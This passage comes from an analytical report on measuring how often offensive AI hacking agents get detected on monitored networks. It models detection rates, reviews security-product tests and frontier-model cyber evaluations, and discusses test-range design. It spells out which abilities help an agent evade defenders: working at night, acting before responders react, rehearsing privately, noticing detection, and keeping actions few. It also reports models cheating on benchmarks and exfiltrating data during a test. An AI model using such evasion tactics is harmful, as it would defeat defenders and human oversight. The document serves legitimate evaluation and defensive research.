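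A few runs are not enough to estimate the rate precisely. If defenders detect none of ten runs of 500 actions, the data are still compatible with a rate of 0.06% per action at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, defenders would have a 26% chance of detecting another run of that length.

### The four steps behind *d*

An evaluator who can't measure *d* directly can estimate the steps that lead to it. For an attack that gives the defender one opportunity,

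*d* = (chance of a log entry) × (chance that the entry raises an alert) × (chance that an analyst investigates the alert and recognises the attack) × (chance that the response comes in time).

Each value is the chance that a step works, given that the earlier steps worked. With made-up values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, *d* is about 0.08. Perfect logging would raise *d* only to 0.09, while doubling the share of alerts that analysts investigate and recognise would raise it to about 0.16. To reach the deterrence threshold of two thirds in the inspection-game example, each of the four steps would have to work about 90% of the time.

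Most attacks give the defender more than one chance to detect them. If *d* is 0.08 for each of ten independent chances, the probability of at least one detection is about 57%. But the chances are rarely independent, since one broken log collector or one overworked analyst can cause the defender to miss all ten.

Sophos' cases give some evidence about the first step. Missing logs were among the most common problems its investigators met. Often the logs had never existed, and in a growing number of cases the company hadn't kept them long enough. Some firewalls deleted their logs after seven days by default, and some after 24 hours. In 29% of cases, investigators found machines without protection software. The cases come from companies that needed help, so they probably overstate how common these problems are among companies in general.

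### Which actions raise an alert

The most useful test for the second step is a competition that penalized hackers for every alert. In *StealthCup*, Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 12 teams its own copy of a simulated company with an office network and an industrial control network. Nine teams came from security and other professional companies, and three were academic. The teams started from a machine inside the office network. Their objectives were to create a new administrator account and to make a simulated pump controller cause a chemical spill.

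Four detection products watched each copy in seven configurations, some with default settings and some with rules the organisers had written for this network. The organisers turned off automatic blocking, so the products could only raise alerts. More severe alerts added more to a team's penalty, and the team with the lowest penalty won. A team could reset its network and score once without consequence, but further resets multiplied its penalty.

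Eight teams completed the office objective, and one also completed the industrial objective. Kern and colleagues then compared the teams' written accounts with the alerts. The teams had used 32 attack techniques, and all the products together raised alerts for only 21 of them (66%). The other 11 raised no alert in any of the seven configurations.

For an ordinary company, that figure could be too high or too low. Few companies run four detection products side by side, so a typical company would probably have missed more. But the contestants saw their alerts on a live display and could change their approach at once, which a real intruder usually can't do. They also attacked from a machine that the products installed on the company's own computers couldn't fully monitor. And the figure counts techniques rather than whole attacks, though a single alert can be enough to detect an intruder who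 uses ten techniques.

Before the event, the organisers tried their planned attacks by hand, and the two products with custom rules detected all of them. The later misses fit what the inspection-game models predict when attackers try to stay hidden, but the comparison is rough because the contestants didn't limit themselves to the planned attacks. Incentives also made a difference, as the team that completed both objectives won the overall prize even though it had the worst stealth score in the office part.

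StealthCup doesn't provide enough data to estimate a detection rate per action. The organisers didn't record what contestants typed, to avoid discouraging them, and the written accounts covered only the runs that teams submitted for scoring. An evaluator testing an AI agent can avoid this gap by having the agent's software save every command and the time it ran.

The best-known tests of detection products come from MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation that maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. For the evaluation that MITRE (2025) released in December, its testers imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for talking its way past login checks, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. The two attacks consisted of 16 steps and 90 sub-steps. MITRE rated each product's response to each sub-step, from no alert to an alert that identified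 the exact technique.

Several vendors advertised perfect results. Sophos, which sells one of the products, reports alerts for all 90 sub-steps and the highest rating for 86 of them. According to a footnote, these results come from the "Configuration Change" run. Chelmo (2026), in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, explains that such changes are adjustments a vendor makes during the test to improve detection. Chelmo also accuses vendors of entering specially tuned versions that customers would never run. This accusation needs some caution because Chelmo is a marketing director at Exabeam, whose own product processes data from these tools. Still, a score obtained after adjustments measures how well a product can do when its makers have seen the attack, and a company facing a new AI agent won't be in that position.

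Participation also fell, from 19 vendors the year before to 11. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among those that did not take part, according to *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, by the American market-research firm Forrester. If vendors that expected poor results were more likely to stay away, the published scores will overstate the performance of the market as a whole.

The number of sub-steps matters more for *d* than whether a product's score is good or perfect. A product that noticed only one sub-step in ten would still have raised about nine alerts over the two attacks. An attack of this length is therefore unlikely to pass without an alert, at least where the product is installed and working. The analysts' response then depends on how many other alerts they have to deal with.

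### Why analysts miss real alerts

Stefan Axelsson explained in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) why most alerts will be false even when intrusion-detection software is very accurate. His argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability after seeing evidence. In his example, a network produces a million log records a day, and two attacks account for 20 of them. If the software flags all 20, the share of alerts that are real depends on how often it also flags the 999,980 harmless records.

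| False-alarm rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 67% |

Even if software catches every attack, as the table assumes, 98% of its alerts are false when it wrongly flags just one harmless record in a thousand. Only a lower false-alarm rate would reduce that share, and lowering the rate usually means missing more attacks.

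An analyst who closes most alerts after a glance is therefore behaving sensibly. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and the team has time to examine 100 of the day's 1,020 alerts, chosen at random. Each alert then has about a 10% chance of being examined. If an attack causes ten alerts, the team has a 64% chance of examining at least one of them, so setting off more alerts still makes an agent more likely to attract attention. The team may still fail to recognise the attack, because an analyst who has found 98 false alerts in every hundred may well mistake a real one for a false alarm, such as a backup program with an expired password.

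StealthCup's results include the share of alerts that were false, though its researchers call this the "false-positive rate". They labelled the alerts by hand for three of the teams. Their paper's summary gives rates above 90% for both open-source products, Wazuh and Suricata, but the detailed results support this only for Wazuh. Its share was between 93% and 95% for two teams and 68% for the third, while Suricata's was between 0% and 14%. Wazuh's share was high partly because it records ordinary logins as low-severity alerts, which are useful to an investigator afterwards but a nuisance to an analyst on duty.

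These shares came from a network with almost no ordinary users. By Axelsson's argument, a larger share of the same software's alerts would be false in a real company, where harmless activity far outnumbers attacks. An evaluator who measures detection on a quiet test range should expect the same distortion, because an agent's actions stand out when nobody else is working. One commercial product in StealthCup raised no false alerts, but the commercial products missed more attacks than the open-source ones.

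The number of alerts in MITRE's tests varied widely between products. Forrester found that one product raised more than a million alerts in the 2024 evaluation, which had three scenarios. Some products raised fewer than 10 alerts of high or critical severity, while another raised more than 5,000. In 2025, products from CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts per scenario, while those from Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Forrester attributes the difference to the first group combining related alerts into a single case. A team can read all of five cases but may not read hundreds of alerts, so two products that notice the same actions can lead to quite different values of *d*.

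MITRE also tested whether products would leave harmless activity alone, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test, in which an attacker changed the settings that decide which login systems a company trusts, because legitimate administrators' work looked too similar. If specialists running a planned attack can't find a fair way to tell it from legitimate work, an analyst with a few minutes per alert will often fail too.

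### Whether the response comes in time

A response helps only if it arrives before the attacker has finished, and Sophos' cases suggest that it often arrives too late. Attackers stole data 78.8 hours after an attack began and 1.87 hours before anybody detected it. Such an attack would count as detected in any statistic on detection, but it is a success for the attacker in the campaign formula, because the company had already lost its files.

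Intruders have also become quicker at the earlier stages. Active Directory controls logins on most company networks, and whoever controls it can usually control the rest of the network. In Sophos' 2025 data, the median intruder tried to reach it 3.4 hours after getting in, down from 11 hours the year before. Mandiant measured how long a group that breaks into networks takes to hand its access to a second group that exploits it. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. No analyst can respond in 22 seconds, but the second group still has work to do after the handover.

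Dwell time ends at detection, so the medians above exclude response time. As a simple model of the response, suppose an alert that an analyst will recognise is equally likely to come at any point in an attack of *T* hours, and the response follows *R* hours later. The probability that the response comes before the attack ends is then 1 − *R*/*T*, or zero if *R* is longer than *T*. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra's two run times with the 78.8 hours that human attackers took to steal data.

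| Time from alert to response | Attack of 5 hours 18 minutes | Attack of 15.4 hours | Attack of 78.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2 hours | 62% | 87% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| 24 hours | 0% | 0% | 70% |

A team that responds the next day would still stop most of the slow attacks but neither of the fast ones. The figures for the agent are rough because its test range had no security team. If the agent had expected one, it might have worked more slowly or stopped sooner. An alert that comes late in the attack, when the agent starts copying files, would also leave less time to respond than in the model.

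Attackers lengthen the delay by working when offices are empty. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware started outside business hours. If attacks were spread evenly over the week, about 70% would start outside the hours of 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. The preference is clearer late at night, as 37% of the attacks that Sophos could time began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., more than twice the share an even spread would give. A company with nobody on duty at night therefore needs a separate, lower estimate of *d* for those hours.

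Automatic responses can act within seconds at any hour, but they can also lock out employees, so most companies will reserve them for alerts that are rarely wrong. An agent that triggers one of these alerts gains nothing from its speed. For other alerts, a faster agent leaves the defender less time to respond, though Sophos suspects that intruders who hurry also produce more detectable activity.

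## Which abilities matter when the defender is watching

On a monitored network, an attacker can do better by succeeding more often or by giving the defender fewer chances to respond. The campaign formula shows how much each is worth. With no limit on attempts, and a defender who inspects a share *q* of them, the chances of success and of being stopped are in the ratio *p* to (1 − *p*)*qd*, so

odds of campaign success = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / (*qd*).

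The numerator is the odds of success on one attempt. Its inverse, (1 − *p*)/*p*, is the average number of failures before a success if nobody intervenes. The noisy model A fails 2.3 times per success, and under full monitoring each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign. The quieter model B fails 5.7 times per success, but each failure has only a 5% chance of ending the campaign. The odds of succeeding before the campaign is ended are about 0.86 for A and 3.5 for B.

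Doubling the odds of success on each attempt has the same effect as halving *d*, but the difficulty depends on how good the agent already is. Agent A would have to raise its success rate from 30% to 46%, while an agent at 90% would only have to reach 95%.

### How much monitoring changes the ranking

With a limit of ten attempts, the two models' chances of success depend on monitoring effort as follows:

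| Monitoring effort *q* | Campaign success, A | Campaign success, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Model A is more dangerous than model B until the defender inspects about a quarter of attempts, after which B is more dangerous. Full monitoring halves A's chance of success but lowers B's by only 12 percentage points.

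The inspection rate at which B overtakes A depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. With a limit of five, B overtakes A only when the defender inspects about 76% of attempts. With a limit of four or fewer, A stays ahead even if the defender inspects every attempt. With a limit of 30, inspecting 1% of attempts is enough to put B ahead. An evaluator who ranks agents for use against monitored networks therefore has to state both the inspection rate and the attempt limit.

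### Which abilities gain and lose weight

Each of a hacking agent's abilities affects the campaign through one or more of the quantities already defined. *L* is again the attacker's loss from getting caught.

| Ability | What it changes | Weight under monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence through trial and error | Number of attempts | Lower |
| Reliability on the first attempt | *p* | Higher |
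| Inferring a system's state from few observations | *p* and *d* | Higher |
| Practising privately | Where the failures happen | Higher |
| Finding unknown weaknesses | *p*, *d* and *L* | Usually higher |
| Acting faster than the response | *d* | Higher |
| Waiting | *q* | Higher |
| Recognising that the defender has noticed | *L* | Higher |
| Stopping | Number of attempts | Higher |

Persistence matters less under monitoring because the defender may end the campaign before the agent has used all its attempts. According to OpenAI, Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. If such a saving let an attacker make 30 attempts for the price of ten, B's chance of success would rise from 0.80 to 0.99 without monitoring, but only from 0.69 to 0.78 with full monitoring. A's would stay at 0.46.

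Persistence within a single attempt can also hurt the attacker. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, allowed up to 1,000 tool calls (commands and other requests to software) per run. If each call carried a 0.1% chance of detection, a defender would catch 63% of the runs that used all 1,000.

Reliability becomes more valuable for the same reason. AISI measures it with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human experts' working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute tracks horizons at 50% and 80%. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1 to 4, which on a monitored network helps an agent as much as cutting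 detection by three-quarters. The 80% horizon is therefore the better guide to what an agent could do there.

An agent that can infer a system's setup from a few responses needs fewer actions per attempt. On an unmonitored range, this mostly saves tokens. But if each action has a 0.1% chance of being detected, cutting an attempt from 500 actions to 100 lowers the chance of detection from 39% to about 10%.

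Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to this skill in *CTFExplorer*. They put 40 vulnerable web services in one environment, let agents decide which to attack, and recorded what share of each agent's observations repeated earlier ones. The share was 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.3% for GPT 5.2. These shares are small, but the measure probably misses much of the avoidable activity, because an observation can be new and still unnecessary.

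An attacker that practises privately can fail where *q* is zero. Suppose rehearsing on a copy doubles A's success rate per attempt on the live network to 0.60. Its chance of succeeding within ten attempts rises from 0.97 to nearly 1 without monitoring, and from 0.46 to 0.75 with full monitoring. GPT-6 Astra did something like this in one of Irregular's tests. It had found a flaw that let a phone app change text messages without permission, and Irregular reports that it tried the exploit on databases of its own before applying it to the target message.

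The ability to find unknown weaknesses combines well with private practice, because attackers can search on their own machines. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a hardened operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, without suggesting where to look. It had a working exploit within 12 hours. A defender is also less likely to have a detection rule for a flaw that nobody has reported. However, the flaw helps only with the step that uses it, and the intruder's later actions can still raise alerts. The attacker also loses a lot if the flaw is exposed, so a higher *L* may lead them to save it for targets with weaker monitoring.

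Speed matters when a person has to respond. AISI's own monitoring detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models on 28 July 2026, and OpenAI says the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes. If an alert is equally likely at any point in an attack of that length, a one-hour response would come in time in 81% of cases. An agent would have to be several times faster to escape a team that responds within an hour, though a typical company's team may be slower.

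Agents can also exploit a flaw before its fix is released. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a run in which the model noticed a recent fix in a program's public source code and guessed that the installed version still had the flaw. It had a working exploit five hours after the developers added the fix, and the release containing that fix came out four days later. But Irregular also found that the model did worse when it had to make time-sensitive decisions, so an agent that writes exploits quickly may not react quickly to a defender.

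Waiting can lower *q* on a real network, though it doesn't help on a range where nothing changes overnight. If a team inspects every attempt by day and a quarter of them at night, waiting until night raises the chance of success from 0.46 to 0.77 for A, the noisy agent, but only from 0.69 to 0.77 for B. An intruder already inside could be detected while waiting, but at the detection rate implied by Mandiant's 14-day median, a 12-hour wait adds only about a 2% risk.

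Before the defender responds, an agent may notice signs that it has been detected. If it leaves then, the campaign still fails, but the attacker may keep the exploit or avoid being identified. With *G* = *L* = 100, an unlimited campaign with A loses 8 on average under full monitoring. If the agent recognised half of all detections in time to leave without loss, it would instead gain 19 on average, and the attack would be worth starting. StealthCup couldn't test this ability because contestants had a live display of their alerts.

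Recognition helps only if the agent then stops, and pass@k cannot give credit for stopping. CTFExplorer makes agents divide their effort among many targets, but its standard agent framework includes a program that abandons a target after a set number of failed tries. The results therefore partly reflect that rule rather than the model's judgement.

Rani and colleagues still found a difference between cautious and wide-ranging models. Gemini 3 Pro submitted 13 flags, of which 11 were correct, while DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted eight, all correct. Gemini 3 Pro ranks higher if wrong flags carry no penalty, but DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks higher if each wrong flag cancels more than 1.5 correct ones. This shows how easily a penalty for failure can reverse a ranking, but it is weak evidence about stealth, because a wrong flag is a false claim rather than an action a defender might detect.

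### Quick thefts and long stays

The campaign formula covers an attack only up to the first success. That is enough for a gang that copies a customer database and leaves, but not for a spy who wants to read a ministry's messages for six months and can still lose access the day after breaking in.

Detection after success therefore needs its own term. A simple choice is to multiply campaign success by the chance of staying hidden for the required time:

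chance of a successful stay of *t* days = campaign success × e⁻ʰᵗ,

where *h* is the daily hazard rate after the break-in. Suppose that under full monitoring A has the hazard rate implied by Mandiant's overall median of 14 days, and B the rate implied by its espionage median of 122 days. Suppose also that this rate is proportional to *q*. The hazard rates are only illustrations, since nobody has measured either kind of agent after a break-in. With up to ten attempts to get in, the results are:

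| Objective | A, *q* = 0.25 | B, *q* = 0.25 | A, *q* = 1 | B, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft that ends at success | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Hidden stay of 30 days | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Hidden stay of 180 days | 0.08 | 0.60 | under 0.01 | 0.25 |

At *q* = 0.25, the two models are equally good at theft, but B is seven times as likely to complete a six-month stay. Speed matters most for the theft and adds little to the stay. During the stay, a model needs to be able to wait and avoid unnecessary actions every day.

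Some thefts fall in between. A thief who takes passwords has to use or sell them before the company discovers the loss and changes them. An evaluator could set *t* for these thefts to the number of days the stolen material needs to remain useful.

### What Irregular's tests found

Irregular has published the longest series of scores that includes an evasion category. Each of its "Atomic" challenges tests one skill in one of three areas: attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. Its scenario suite, CyScenarioBench, tests whole operations. The table combines the September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra with the earlier assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex.

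| Model | Network attacks | Exploitation | Evasion | Scenarios solved at least once | Average scenario success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | none | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | none | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier assessment | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 | 94% | 85% | 51% | 6 of 10 | 27% |
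| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

Evasion scores have barely changed while everything else has improved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56% in one assessment and 51% in the other, and that gap is larger than most of the gaps between successive models. These scores therefore can't show whether evasion is improving slowly or not at all, but they rule out a rise like the one in scenarios.

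The September assessment also included FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Not long ago, no model had solved any of the scenarios, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, also solved none in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It often completed an early stage but failed to carry its progress through the rest, which Irregular attributed more to weak sustained execution than to a lack of technique. Its successor, GLM-5.3, solved 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model,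 according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

An agent can become more dangerous on a monitored network without getting better at evading detection. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average scenario success rose from 27% to 59%, which multiplies the odds of success on one attempt by 3.9. If *d* were 0.5 for both, the chance of success in a long campaign would rise from 43% to 74%. This estimate is rough because it treats all scenarios as equally hard and makes the doubtful assumption that detection didn't affect the scores.

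### What the scores cannot separate

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is closer to a monitored network than AISI's ranges are. Irregular describes simulated employees and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions, and says an agent moving between machines must account for the risk of detection. But the measurements it lists concern planning, such as wrong choices between routes and dead ends, and none of them counts detections. Irregular also acknowledges that its tools for tracking how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

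A 59% success rate can therefore come from very different agents. Suppose one agent gets stuck in 41% of its attempts, and the defender never notices. Another fails just as often, but always because the defender catches it and ends the campaign. With up to ten attempts, the first agent is almost certain to succeed at least once, while the second still has a 59% chance.

The evasion score has a similar problem. An average of 52% could mean that GPT-6 Astra passes every challenge about half the time, or that it always passes half of them and never passes the rest. Its actual results fall between these two cases. The model solved 20 of the 22 Atomic challenges at least once, and since it averaged 100% in the other two areas, both of the challenges it never solved must have tested evasion. In the earlier assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 at least once but averaged 56% on evasion. Counting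 a challenge as solved after any success therefore gave Sol a perfect score on evasion, the area where a failed attempt is most likely to end a real attack.

The published scores don't show why the evasion attempts failed either. An agent may have finished the task but raised an alert, in which case it needs more stealth, or stayed undetected without finishing, in which case it needs more skill. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) does separate task success from stealth, and found that no model achieved both in more than 54% of runs. Even without defenders, AISI's ranges can't show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because its planning broke down over a long attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

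A model's success in hacking tests can also come partly from memory rather than skill. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code, the model's recall of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Pogorelec reports that Irregular had seen the same thing in closed models. In an example from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, remembered a different one in the same software, and used that instead.

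If a target runs public code, an agent that remembers a flaw in that code can exploit it as well as one that discovers the flaw, and needs fewer experiments that the defender might detect. It loses this advantage on a company's private software, where it would have to investigate and its failures would again give the defender something to detect. An agent that rarely fails on familiar code could therefore look much less likely to be detected than it would be on an unfamiliar network.

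## Building a test network with a working defender

To measure how often an agent gets caught, an evaluator needs a test network where a defender can notice the agent and act. The evaluator must decide who defends the network, what happens to the agent when it is detected, and what carries over from one attempt to the next. The evaluator must also choose how much ordinary activity the network has and what to tell the agent about the monitoring, since both choices can change the results substantially.

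Four studies from 2026 put AI agents on ranges with some form of defence. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) set an AI attacker against an AI defender. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reused two of those networks with attackers told to imitate five known state-backed hacking groups. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a Windows network with endpoint protection. Liu and colleagues' ranges have antivirus software and decoys, and a few have a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

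| Study | Networks with defences | Defender | Attacking models | Data on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Four, with 6 to 30 machines | AI agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Times for a few runs |
| Balassone and colleagues | Two, with about 15 and 20 machines | AI agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Time to first detection in 20 runs |
| Liu and colleagues | Some of eight, with 156 machines in all | Antivirus, decoys, simulated defender | Six, including GPT-5.5 | Described but not counted |
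| Mamun and colleagues | One | Endpoint protection | Five, including GPT-5.1 | None |

### Who defends the network

The options differ in cost, in how closely one run repeats another, and in how much they resemble a real security team.

| Defender | Cost | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | Low | High | Nobody responds |
| Automatic blocking | Low | High | Fast responses, but no triage |
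| AI agent | $1 to $63 per one-hour session in published tests | Varies between runs | Can investigate and respond, but may do things no company would |
| Human team | Many hours of skilled work | Varies with skill and practice | Closest to a real company, though the team expects an attack |

With silent logging, detection software raises alerts but nobody acts on them. The evaluator can work out afterwards when different security teams would have stopped the agent. If the first alert that an analyst would recognise came two hours into a run, a team that responds in 15 minutes would have stopped the agent at 2 hours 15 minutes, and a team that takes eight hours would have stopped it at 10 hours. This works only up to the first response, because the later log entries come from an agent that nobody had disturbed.

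Automatic blocking adds responses that software can make by itself. In one of Liu and colleagues' ranges, a program quarantines suspicious files and cuts off malicious connections. Mamun and colleagues' endpoint protection was a similar obstacle. The first of nine steps in one of their attacks included switching it off on the target machine, and in one run the agent needed four tries. On a monitored network, each failed try could have alerted an analyst, but the researchers left detection to future work. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1) completed all nine steps in their best runs when they followed an expert's plan. Protection that nobody monitors can lower *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but a test like this can't be used to estimate *d*.

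An AI defender can read alerts, decide which ones matter, and block addresses, change passwords or isolate machines. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' one-hour sessions, a single agent controlling every machine cost between $1.31 and $6.41, while separate agents on each machine cost between $2.15 and $63 in total. The defender's choices vary between runs, so one run per setting is weak evidence. The defender can also make serious mistakes. In one session, a defender changed the login settings on its own machine and locked itself out permanently.

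Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see it as an advantage that AI defenders improve along with the models, which keeps the range difficult. But this also makes models harder to compare over time, because a more capable attacker could score lower than its predecessor if it faces a newer defender. An evaluator can avoid this by testing every attacker against one fixed version of the defender as well as against newer versions.

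Human responders are the most realistic choice, but they require the most analyst time. Twelve runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would occupy an analyst for 185 hours. After a few runs, the analyst would also know what the attack looks like. A less time-consuming compromise is to log the runs silently and have analysts triage the alerts later, mixed with alerts from periods with no attacker. This tests whether analysts recognise the attack, but not whether they would have stopped it.

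### How much the AI defenders reduced success

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that AI defenders reduced attackers' success to 0–55%. Balassone and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later described the result as a reduction by 0–55%. The data support the first version. On a simulated company network of about 20 machines, the attacker compromised 11 machines without a defender and 6 with one. Six is 55% of 11, so the defender reduced the attacker's success to 55% of its original level, a reduction of 45%.

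That range also leaves out the defenders' worst results. The next table includes them and adds runs defended by alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the company behind the study. Success means capturing flags on the networks with 6 and 30 machines, and taking full control of machines on the company and military networks.

| Network | Defender | Success without defender | Success with defender | Share remaining |
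|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | On one machine | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 6 machines | On or controlling every machine | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 machines | On one machine | 20 | 18–21 | 90–105% |
| 30 machines | On or controlling every machine | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Military | Either model | 16 | 0 | 0% |

The results range from 0% to 105%, and the upper end means that the defender made no difference. Even in the 55% result, the defender lost, because the attacker still gained control of the company's login system. The attack took 12 hours 9 minutes, about three times as long as without a defender.

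The zeros are less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders quickly set every machine's firewall to refuse connections, which made all the servers unreachable. A real company couldn't do this, because its staff and customers would lose access too.

The zero on the military network has a different problem. The defended runs lasted less than seven hours, but the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take 16 machines without a defender. The run with alias2-mini as the defender lasted 4 hours 39 minutes, so it is fairer to compare its zero with the three machines the attacker took in an undefended session of about four hours. Alias2-mini never detected the attacker. Existing strong passwords and limits on repeated logins kept the attacker out.

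In Balassone and colleagues' 20 runs, the network's setup also seemed to matter more than detection. The attacker won all ten runs on the company network, taking 4.6 machines on average against Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against alias2-mini. It won none of the ten on the military network, whose parts were better separated. This split depends partly on scoring, because two runs each ended with two compromised machines, and the researchers counted one for the attacker and the other for the defender. In the run counted for the defender, the attacker compromised the machines after the defender's session had ended. The researchers concluded that the most useful defensive action was changing default passwords on security tools, not responding to the attack.

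In both studies, the defender spent 30 minutes securing these two networks before the attacker started. The results therefore mix prevention with detection, and only detection belongs in *d*. An evaluator could separate the two by letting the defender prepare, saving a copy of the secured network, and attacking that copy with and without an active defender. The difference between the two results would come from detection and response.

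An evaluator also needs to stop the defender from winning by shutting everything down. Sommestad's *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026) describes a range at the Swedish Defence Research Agency that does this by penalizing disruption. The range is a fictional aircraft-maintenance network of 37 machines. The defender loses points for each minute a machine is compromised, and also for each minute it keeps a machine shut down. Blocking a machine's traffic carries half the penalty of a shutdown.

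Suppose the defender loses 6 points a minute for a compromised machine and 4 for a shutdown. If a shutdown always stops the attack, it is worthwhile only when the chance that the machine is compromised exceeds two thirds. If blocking lost the defender 2 points and worked equally well, it would be worthwhile above one third. Under these rules, the defender has to look for evidence before it acts, as a real security team does.

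### What a detection does to the agent

When the defender detects the agent, the range can record the detection and let the agent continue, remove some of its access, or end the run. Balassone and colleagues measured stealth as the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first sign of noticing. Defenders noticed the attacker in 13 runs, after between 8 minutes and about two hours, with a median of 30 minutes. Balassone and colleagues report three undetected attackers in their text but list four in their table. The other three runs gave no usable result.

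Early detection didn't lead to better outcomes. In the run where the defender detected the attacker after 8 minutes, the attacker still went on to compromise all 12 machines. On the company network, defenders noticed the attacker in seven of ten runs and lost all seven. Time to first detection measures how quickly a defender recognises an attack, while *d* also requires a response that stops it. An evaluator who used 0.7 as *d* in the campaign formula would greatly overstate the attacker's risk on this network.

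Ending the run at the first alert would overstate it even more. Ending it at the first effective response is more reasonable, but assumes the attacker cannot get back in. If the run continues after a response, the evaluator can also learn something about *g*, the chance that an attacker regains access.

In one run on the military network, the Claude Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in, without success. If the researchers had stopped the run at the block, they would have saved six hours but wouldn't have known whether the block held.

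The Swedish range takes the opposite approach. The machine where the attacker starts has no monitoring software, and defenders can't touch it, so they can never expel the attacker completely. This guarantees two hours of data from every run. But because detection can't end a campaign, the runs can't measure how often a campaign would survive.

Continuing the run after the defender responds, and logging the time of every response, gives the evaluator the most options for analysis. The evaluator can later calculate the result as if the first response had ended the campaign, and can also see what happened after it. Continuing takes more computing, and the agent shouldn't learn that being detected has no lasting effect.

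### What carries over between attempts

Most test networks start each attempt from the same saved copy of the network. The Swedish researchers restored the network, waited half an hour for it to settle, and then ran the attack for two hours, which allowed eight runs a day. Liu and colleagues also clean up after every run, so an agent that trips a decoy in one attempt faces a defender that isn't on alert in the next.

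To measure a campaign, the evaluator should keep the network's state between attempts and restore it only between campaigns, so that locked accounts, blocked addresses and changed passwords stay as the last attempt left them. The defender should keep its notes and the attacker should keep any passwords it has stolen, as they would on a real network. Because earlier attempts then affect later ones, ten campaigns of five attempts each give only ten independent results, and the evaluator has to run more attempts to get the same amount of independent data.

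The agent also carries information forward in its own memory, but some of it can be lost. In sessions longer than eight hours, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attacker produced more text than the model could read at once. Its software summarised the older messages, dropping passwords and scan results, so the agent scanned some machines again. Repeated scans can raise more alerts on a monitored network, and the agent would look less stealthy because of a limitation in its software. Having the agent save its findings to files reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Two evaluators could therefore measure different values of *d* for the same model if they gave it different ways to keep notes.

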